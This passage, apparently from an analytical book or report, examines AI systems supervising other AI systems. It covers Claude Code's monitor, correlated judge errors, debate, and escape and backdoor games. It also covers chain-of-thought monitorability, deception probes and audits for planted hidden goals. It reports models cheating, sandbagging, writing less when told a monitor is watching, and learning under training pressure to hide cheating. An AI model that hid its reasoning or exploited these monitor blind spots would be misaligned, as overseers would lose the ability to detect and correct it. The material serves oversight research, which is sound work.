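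So the patterns affect behaviour. But no emotion was simply good or bad. Weakening "nervous" led to more blackmail, with fewer moral doubts in the model's reasoning. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users when it should not. For example, strengthening "loving" led it to encourage a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters, while weakening "loving" made it challenge the belief more bluntly.

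This somewhat resembles Bloom's complaint about people, since warmth towards one person got in the way of accurate judgement. It also suggests that making an AI supervisor as calm and kind as possible could make it too accommodating. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all negative emotion patterns might leave a model unable to recognise concerning situations. They did not test this. Their experiments changed the model's own behaviour, and nobody yet knows whether weakening the "afraid" or "angry" patterns would lower its hit rate when it reviews someone else's actions.

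### Why the results do not show that a model feels

A model could pass the emotional intelligence tests by learning how people write about emotions, without feeling any. The emotion patterns are harder to dismiss because they influence what the model does, but they differ from human emotions. They seem to track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person's sadness can last all day. The same patterns also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so a strong "afraid" pattern may only mean that someone in the text is afraid.

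Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and make no claim about experience. Better measurements of the patterns would not settle whether a model feels anything, because the dispute over whether the right processing is enough for conscious experience applies to emotions too. Elamrani describes an argument that it is not enough, in which the philosopher Ned Block imagined a hundred billion people, each doing the job of one brain cell and signalling to the others by radio. Together they would copy the organisation of a human brain, but Block found it implausible that the system as a whole would feel anything. Someone who shares his intuition will not accept any finding about what a model's emotion patterns do as proof that it feels.

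### A standing priority on signs of distress

A supervisor may not need an answer to that question if something else can serve the same function as feeling. The benefits office could give its monitor a standing instruction to look first at any refusal whose file shows signs of distress, such as an eviction notice, a hungry child or a medical emergency. The monitor would be moved in the sense defined earlier, because distress would change what it did.

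How much this would help depends on how strongly distress is associated with wrongful refusal. Suppose signs of distress appear in half of the benefits program's 242 wrongful refusals and in a fifth of its 990 correct ones. Reviewers following the instruction would select 319 files, of which 121 (38 per cent) would be wrongful refusals, compared with about 20 per cent of all refusals. They would find nearly twice as many wrongful refusals per file, but their selection would omit the other 121 wrongful refusals.

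Distress is only weak evidence of a mistake, because people whom the program refused correctly can also be desperate. It is better evidence of how much harm a mistake would do. If missing one family's wrongful refusal is four times as bad as usual because they will lose their home, the best threshold β* falls to a quarter of its normal value, and the monitor should flag their file on much weaker evidence. A caseworker's alarm probably lowers her own threshold in a similar way, but the office can set the monitor's threshold openly and apply it to every applicant.

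The instruction would share some of empathy's faults. It would favour people who describe their suffering well, and applicants might learn which words to use. It would also miss harm that causes no visible distress, such as an undiscovered data leak or a refusal that an applicant accepts in silence. A fixed list of signs would do badly with unforeseen kinds of suffering. A language model could do better with these, since the "afraid" pattern rose with the painkiller dose even though the user expressed no fear.

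The office would also have to decide what the monitor does after it finds distress. Earp and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that declines to discuss a user's loneliness and suggests looking elsewhere for help. That response might suit a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure in a mental health app. A monitor that reviews benefit decisions should probably pass the file to a person quickly rather than try to comfort the applicant.

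The instruction cannot give that person a motive. A monitor risks nothing by flagging a file, so it needs no courage. The caseworker who receives the file may still have to defy her manager to reopen it, and the staff who processed Robodebt notices show how easily people can put targets first. Concern for the applicant or a strong sense of duty might motivate her to do so. The office could also make the decision easier by leaving reopened files out of her targets.

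## AI systems as supervisors of other AI systems

The benefits monitor only chose which files a caseworker should read first. A coding agent can produce more actions than anyone has time to read, so some monitors allow or block actions on their own. A monitor can check each command before it runs, without the boredom a person might feel after reading fifty of them. In Anthropic's August trial, the monitor blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did.

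People may also be unable to judge the work, however much time they have. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes "scalable oversight" as the problem of reliably supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. Another AI system could supervise them, but it may have the same faults it is meant to catch.

### A two-stage check on a coding agent

Anthropic described Claude Code's monitor in March 2026. The agent can read files, search code and edit files inside the project without going through it, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits in git. The monitor checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

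The monitor was itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results. The explanations are a risk because an agent that has misread a request can give a persuasive reason for its mistake, such as claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Tool results are a risk because they may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page.

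Removing this material makes some actions harder to judge. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. But when Anthropic restored the material, the monitor did worse on real cases of overreach. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

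The check has two stages. In the first, the monitor gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. Any action that passes runs immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the monitor rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Only a small share of actions need this slower reasoning.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
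|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the 850 false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught, and it cannot catch any that the first stage missed. Calculated from the false alarms and the 52 real cases, d′ (sensitivity) rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, and c (criterion) rises from about −0.1 to 0.8. So the reasoning makes the monitor better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but less likely to block actions overall.

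The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The monitor might miss more of those cases.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If the monitor misses a harmful action, it prompts neither a retry nor a request to the user.

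### Why consent is harder to judge than danger

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might tell an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the project's recorded history. The monitor treats the user's phrase as permission to overwrite it. It can also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

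Danger is easier for a monitor to judge than consent, because most of the evidence of danger is in the command, while consent depends on what the user meant. A user who says "clean up" might want the history overwritten or might be horrified to see it happen. If the words are the same in both cases, more reasoning about them may not help. Anthropic tried changing the monitor's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. Asking the user would often settle the matter, but asking frequently would bring back the prompts the monitor was meant to replace.

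Consent is even harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. To a monitor watching the second agent, the first agent's instructions look like the user's own request. Anthropic therefore also checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with what the user asked for.

### Correlated errors

Adding a second monitor can catch more harm, but it helps less if the two monitors have correlated errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance predicts. If each monitor misses 17 per cent of harmful acts and their mistakes are unrelated, about 3 per cent of harmful acts will get past both (0.17 × 0.17). That figure rises to 17 per cent if they always make the same mistakes.

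Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent, and they will choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent, so chance agreement is 81.3 per cent. The standard correction is:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

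If both models are right on 85 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on another five, they agree on 90 per cent. Correcting for the 81.3 per cent agreement expected from independent models gives (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. On this scale, 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a version of this measure that also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split don't count as opposite answers. They then had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without giving the judges the correct answers.

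The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model's 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). The link between similarity and score remained for all nine judges after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

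In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe how shared errors mislead an AI model that judges another model's answers. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

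These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones by asking them to choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The study converts such a correlation, r, into an effective number of independent judges:

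effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

These three judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten weaker judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5. If two monitors each missed 17 per cent of harmful acts and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, about 11 per cent of harmful acts would get past both, compared with about 3 per cent if their errors were independent.

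A panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was more independent, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons where the strong judges were individually right only 71 per cent of the time. Its majority vote was right in 71.3 per cent of these cases, compared with 68 per cent for the strong judges' majority vote. Diversity seems most useful where even the best judges are often wrong.

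Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges would all "fail" a question whose official answer was wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim changed up to 10 per cent of the answers at random and found that the correlation barely changed. But they report this check for the ten weaker judges, which made many mistakes of their own, and wrong answers in the key would matter more for judges that seldom err. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge, and it also lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

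### Do models favour their own work?

Several studies have reported that language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. This preference isn't necessarily bias, because a model's own answer may be better. Even when it is worse, the question may have been too hard for the model to identify the better answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this second explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions that a judge had answered badly, replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. About half of the earlier results remained statistically significant after this comparison. One small Llama model had chosen its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers even more often. A Gemma model did favour its own inferior answers,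 by about 23 percentage points.

Other results are also mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that some models, when judging image captions, favour their own and those of related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models favour model-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that is right, using another company's model as the judge would not remove the bias.

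*Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the author labels on cybersecurity plans, for example by putting Claude's name on ChatGPT's plan. On average, seeing its own name on a plan did not change an AI judge's score. But models can identify their own work in other ways. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model it had written something had little effect. Placing an action in the model's own earlier turn of a conversation had a much larger effect, and the model often rated that action as safer or more correct than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

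In one test, models wrote code to fix software problems and then rated it. When they rated it in a new conversation, a working fix had a 99 per cent chance of scoring higher than a failed one. This fell to 89 per cent when they rated the code in the same response that contained it, mainly because they inflated the ratings of incorrect code. In another setting, bias towards its own work made a model five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of planted instructions. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

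The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, and much weaker when it judged work by other models or people. A company that tests a self-checking agent on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how much the agent will catch in use. With a separate monitor such as Anthropic's, the agent does not grade its own last action, though the monitor may still miss the same problems the agent would.

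### Debate and criticism

A weaker supervisor might be able to judge a stronger system if another strong system helps. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge might miss a flaw in a long argument but could recognise it once the opponent points it out. In the case of the deleted branches, one model could argue that the user authorised the deletion, and the other could reply that the user never mentioned the remote server.

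Debate depends on errors being easy to expose. A dishonest debater might make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't show the judge where. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* notes recent theoretical work on when debate remains reliable despite such obfuscated arguments. The two debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge, or share a false belief that neither challenges.

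In model criticism, one model lists the problems in another system's work and a person checks them. This suits work where a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as a division by zero in a calculation. But a critic that always reports problems would raise many false alarms, and an empty list doesn't prove that the work is sound. There is also reason to use a separate critic. Khullar and colleagues cite 2025 research by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors from other sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

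### How supervision scales with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much less capable a supervisor can be than the system it supervises before supervision fails. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" supervises and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the supervision.

The researchers measured ability using Elo, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They took each model's general ability score from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. They also rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game. From these ratings, they estimated how often supervision would succeed if the system were 400 points more capable than its supervisor.

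| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a secret killer among them through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer finds a hidden fault added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing, even though it looks like the best result, because a judge who picks a side at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better on most of the question sets, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. This agrees with earlier experiments in which interacting with a stronger model could improve a judge's accuracy. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard.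 Stronger models were better at producing faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to find.

The games are simpler than real supervision. The researchers told the models to act as opponents, and the escape in Wargames was fictional. The percentages are most useful for showing that performance can vary greatly between tasks at the same capability gap.

### Chains of supervisors

If a 400-point gap is too wide, a chain of supervisors might cross it in smaller steps. A trusted weak model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

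The formulas show when this helps. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first supervisor. In an even game, a supervisor and a system of the same general ability each win half the time. A game that favours the supervisor gives it an advantage equivalent to 400 points.

| Steps in the chain | Success in an even game | Success in a game that favours the supervisor |
|---:|---:|---:|
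| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

In the even game, extra steps only add chances to fail. When supervising is easier than evading supervision, four steps are much better than one, but eight are worse than four, and even the best of these chains fails two times in three. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes supervision can be trusted to supervise, but a harmful tendency missed at the second step could affect every later one.

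### Who checks the checker?

If an AI system needs a supervisor because it may be wrong, an AI supervisor needs one too, and so does that supervisor's supervisor. A company can end this regress only by comparing a supervisor's decisions with something it has better reason to trust.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim recommend using a small set of cases for which people have already established the right answers to measure each AI judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. People then have to check a few hundred examples carefully instead of reviewing every action. They can still make mistakes, but they have time to think and can ask others.

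Monitors can also be tested without an answer key. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses logic to work out which levels of accuracy are consistent with the judges' answers. Suppose two monitors classify the same 100 actions as harmful or harmless and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them. If the company requires each monitor to be at least 90 per cent accurate, they can make at most 20 mistakes between them, so at least one has failed. The test can prove that a monitor has failed, but it cannot prove that both are accurate enough, because they may both be wrong when they agree. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often and the test is less likely to detect a failure.

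### Separating the judge from the company

Anthropic makes the agent, the monitor and the default rules that the monitor applies. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that such an arrangement is not governance. He compares it to a football team refereeing its own match, and points out that companies don't audit their own accounts and drug makers don't approve their own medicines. Even if an internal check were flawless, outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. He also argues that a check built into a system will fail when the system does.

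Sawaf proposes a separate layer between the AI system and its users. It would examine everything that passes in either direction, follow rules set by public authorities, and answer to a body other than the company. Outsiders could inspect its decisions. The proposal is theoretical and untested.

The main objection is that only the company can see inside its system. Sawaf replies that bank supervisors and drug regulators have inside access without belonging to the firms they oversee, and that an external layer could be designed with similar access. That seems possible, though the layer would read much private material, and its mistakes would affect every user.

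Separating the judge from the company addresses conflicts of interest better than correlated errors. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's main test, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. An independent judge would have no reason to hide the company's failures, but if it were built on a similar model, it could still overlook many of the same harms. An internal team can add a check that fails in different ways, such as a simple filter that blocks all deletions on a shared server.

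The strongest case for outside involvement is in deciding what counts as harm. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a developer's safety team or management should not decide alone which risks are morally acceptable, and that the decision should involve finding out what society accepts. Anthropic's monitor comes with more than 20 default rules about what to block. Users can change these rules, but a user's colleague whose branches the agent deletes has no say in them.

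### The four conditions applied to a monitor

A monitor, like the filter that would have saved the git branches, needs to meet rough counterparts of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions. Anthropic's monitor has considerable causal power because it can stop a command before it runs. But it can stop only the actions that reach it, and an ordinary edit inside the project would not reach it, even if the edit caused harm.

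An AI supervisor can read a complicated command in full every time, unlike a tired person. But it lacks information about what the user meant, can't see the contents of the files the agent has read, and can't ask a colleague whether a branch is still in use. There is limited evidence that models can introspect, so it may also fail to detect when its own judgement is unreliable.

For an AI monitor, the counterpart of human self-control is applying the same standard throughout a long session and to every user. A monitor does not need sleep, but Khullar and colleagues found that moving an action to a different part of the conversation can change the monitor's verdict. Repeating the same test cases in different positions would reveal some of this inconsistency.

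A monitor's closest equivalent to fitting intentions is a reliable tendency to block what its role requires it to block. Good written rules are not enough to ensure that a monitor has this tendency. The monitor that mistook "clean up the PR" for permission did so even though, under its rules, a vague request does not authorise everything the agent chooses to do.

Like the filter, a monitor cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, so a person or a company has to be. The user may have chosen to run the agent without prompts, but only Anthropic knows how the monitor performs across many sessions and can change how it works. It would be unfair to blame the user for a miss they had no way of seeing.

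## Reading a system's reasoning and internal states

Claude Code's monitor receives the agent's commands but not its reasons for issuing them. An agent might delete remote branches after noting in its chain of thought that the user probably meant only the local ones. Another might issue the same command because it misread the request. A supervisor who could read their reasoning would know which agent had noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway. Researchers look for such evidence in a model's chain of thought and activations, and through audits for hidden objectives.

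### Why hard tasks put reasoning into text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer passes activations in one direction through a fixed number of layers. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it as new input. Reasoning that takes more steps than the layers can handle therefore has to pass through text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

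Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for monitoring on this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from competing AI companies, universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, though they may not have needed to. The need is a more dependable basis for monitoring, because a model can lose the tendency without losing any ability.

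Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, a reader may not see the harm. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions take little thought. Deleting branches, for example, requires very little. If a task was easy, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

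### How much a monitor can infer

In December 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for this, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes and reuses. One model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. The question may be whether a planted hint changed the model's answer, which theorem it used in a proof, or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The researchers know the right answer in each case. They combine the monitor's two rates in one score:

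score = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with a 90 per cent hit rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores 0.25.

In these tests, monitors that read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, and longer chains of thought generally improve their performance further. The benefit is greatest when the action looks innocent. For example, a model that fails a safety test on purpose gives the same wrong answers as one that cannot do better, so only its reasoning could reveal the difference. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough on their own.

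Reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In one OpenAI test, a model described a prohibited change as a permitted one, and a monitor that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions accepted the description.

### Influences that the text leaves out

A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

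| How the text misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Plant a hint that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs to write something, but the words do not reflect the computation | Alter the text, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model carries information in its exact choice of words | Reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and check whether performance falls |

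*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to opposite questions, such as "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?"

Some researchers have argued that such failures occur only when the model could have answered without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that were too hard for the models to do without doing so. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, read a patient's record and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers deleted one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought to see how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis.

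The change in accuracy gives a minimum for how often the fact mattered:

minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

If a model is right 50 per cent of the time with the patient's sex and 40 per cent without it, sex must have influenced at least 20 per cent of its correct answers. A faithful chain of thought should cite sex as a factor at least that often. In the experiment, the minimum was 19 per cent for the patient's sex and 24 per cent for an entry about thyroxine, a hormone treatment. The reasoning almost never cited either as a factor, even when the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching the diagnosis without writing out its reasoning.

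The patient's sex or the thyroxine entry might have left the written reasoning unaffected and changed the answer only in a last unwritten step. Bürger and colleagues tested this by taking reasoning written without the fact and inserting the fact just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7 per cent of the full effect for sex and 14 per cent for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, which the fact changed without being mentioned.

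The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have, and the task was harmless. Bürger and colleagues still expect a model to reveal a plan that takes many consecutive steps of its own. But a bias doesn't require a plan, so if a hiring program used an applicant's sex in this way, a recruiter could read all of its reasoning and find nothing wrong. The researchers' method of comparing decisions with and without a fact would be more likely to expose the bias.

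### How training can teach concealment

Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. When the reward depends only on the final result, making the reasoning look good does not directly increase it. Korbak and colleagues consider this one reason the reasoning can contain admissions that a polished answer would leave out.

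A developer who finds such an admission may be tempted to penalise it. In a hypothetical coding task, honest work earns 0.3 points on average and cheating earns 1 point. The developer deducts 1 point whenever a monitor finds cheating in the chain of thought.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---:|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 |

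Under the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, but cheating without saying so earns the most. If the model ever does this, training will reinforce it. The monitor's alarms will then stop, and the developer could mistake this for better behaviour.

Training can also put pressure on the chain of thought indirectly. Training a model to give attractive final answers may change its reasoning too, since the same network writes both. If developers fix only the training tasks where the monitor catches cheating, the tasks where it misses cheating remain, and training on those can favour models that reveal less. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought many times.

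Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how training the reasoning itself affects monitoring. They do not propose banning such training, because some forms of it might make models reason more safely. A more cautious arrangement would let the monitor block actions and alert people but exclude its verdicts from the training reward.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that monitors could learn substantially less from its chain of thought than from those of earlier models. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote at length, but not in every test. In some tests, planted information changed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

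Astra also depends less on written reasoning than Sol does. AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes with a 50% success rate. For Sol, the equivalent time was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra's result may be inflated if its training data contained some of the problems.

Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything. But in one test Astra wrote less when OpenAI merely told it that a monitor was reading, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning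 then caught a smaller share of cases. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every case.

The argument that a model must write out its reasoning has held up better on hard problems. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while doing other work, choosing problems that Astra could not solve without writing. A monitor with full access always noticed the extra reasoning. The present risk therefore lies mostly in harmful tasks that Astra can do with little or no written reasoning, and the number of such tasks has grown.

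OpenAI does not know what caused the greater control. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that changes in the model's design are not the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which allows more computation before the model writes anything, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

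Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. These reports rely mainly on private tests that differ between companies, so Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have access to the unedited chains of thought.

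OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because its tests showed the model respecting restrictions more often than Sol. In one test, the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor look for misbehaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags for the same conduct. Tests that scored actions directly also favoured Astra, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

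### Probes

A probe looks for signs of a problem in the model's activations, whether or not the model writes anything. The simplest kind is linear and calculates

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one point in the text, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b moves every score up or down by the same amount. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The probe can turn the score into a probability with 1 / (1 + e^−score), which gives about 67 per cent here. A real model has thousands of activations at each point.

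To set the weights, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record h each time, and adjust w and b until false statements score high and true ones score low. They leave the model itself unchanged. The probe may instead learn another difference between the two groups, such as the length of the conversation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contain such a statement, and balanced the two halves for length and number of messages. Most of the labels can be determined from the conversation itself, for example when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used.

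To check an agent's work, the researchers add a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. They supply the answer "Yes" and record the probe's score, then do the same with "No". If "No" looks much more like a lie than "Yes", the probe flags the step.

They then tested the probes on long agent tasks very different from the mostly simple conversations used in training. In some runs, the agent had secret instructions to do something the user had not requested. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful step scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The best probes reached 98.7 per cent on one set of tasks and 98.0 on another. The strongest monitors that read the agent's actions as text reached 97.7 and 97.6.

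The gap can be wider at a practical threshold. With the false-alarm rate set at 1 per cent, the best probe on one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did. But Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each threshold using the same steps they used to measure the hit rate, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new work. Even at 1 per cent, most alarms would be false if only one step in 10,000 were harmful.

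The comparison also favours probes because the text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning. It shows that probes can compete with monitors that see only the agent's actions, a limit that may become usual if chains of thought get less informative. The best results came from probes that are more elaborate than the linear formula and combine many layers and points in the text. On the open model Kimi K3, two of these scored 98 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for a set of linear probes.

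### Lies that leave no trace in the words

Some lies can't be detected from the text alone, because the same denial may be a lie from one model and the truth from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe, which reads a model's internal states, on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. On five of the models, the probe rated a false denial as more likely to be a lie than a true one between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent of the time. On two others, the figures were 81 and 83 per cent. An earlier study of seven of these models had found probes ineffective, so the result may depend heavily on the type of probe and its training data.

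For the eighth model, which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the figure was only 63 per cent. It rose to 93 per cent when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suspect that without the example, the model did not "believe" it had the goal, so its denial was not a lie by their definition.

Another case supports that explanation. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, but to behave normally with users of the free service. With business customers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 2 per cent of the honest ones, a d′ of about 3.6. With free users, it flagged only 2 per cent of denials of the same goal at the same false-alarm rate, no better than chance at that threshold. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user could therefore miss the goal.

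A probe for lies would also miss the deleted branches if the agent believed the user had authorised the deletion, because its false statements would not be lies. Only people with access to a model's activations can use a probe, and for most leading models that means the company that made it.

### Audits for hidden objectives

An audit is a broader search for what a model might do, usually before its release. If an audit finds no problems, the model may have none, or the auditors may have missed them. One way to test the auditors is to plant an objective in a model and see whether they discover it.

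In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its own training, and to avoid revealing that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies.

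The exercise is good evidence that a hidden objective can be found, but four teams are too few to separate the effects of access and skill. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because the training data contain the material used to plant it.

Automating the search for hidden goals has proved harder than checking for a suspected one. The probes in *Telling FIBS* test a model's denial of one particular goal, so someone has to think of that goal first. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which tools for reading a model's internal states did not help an automated auditing agent.

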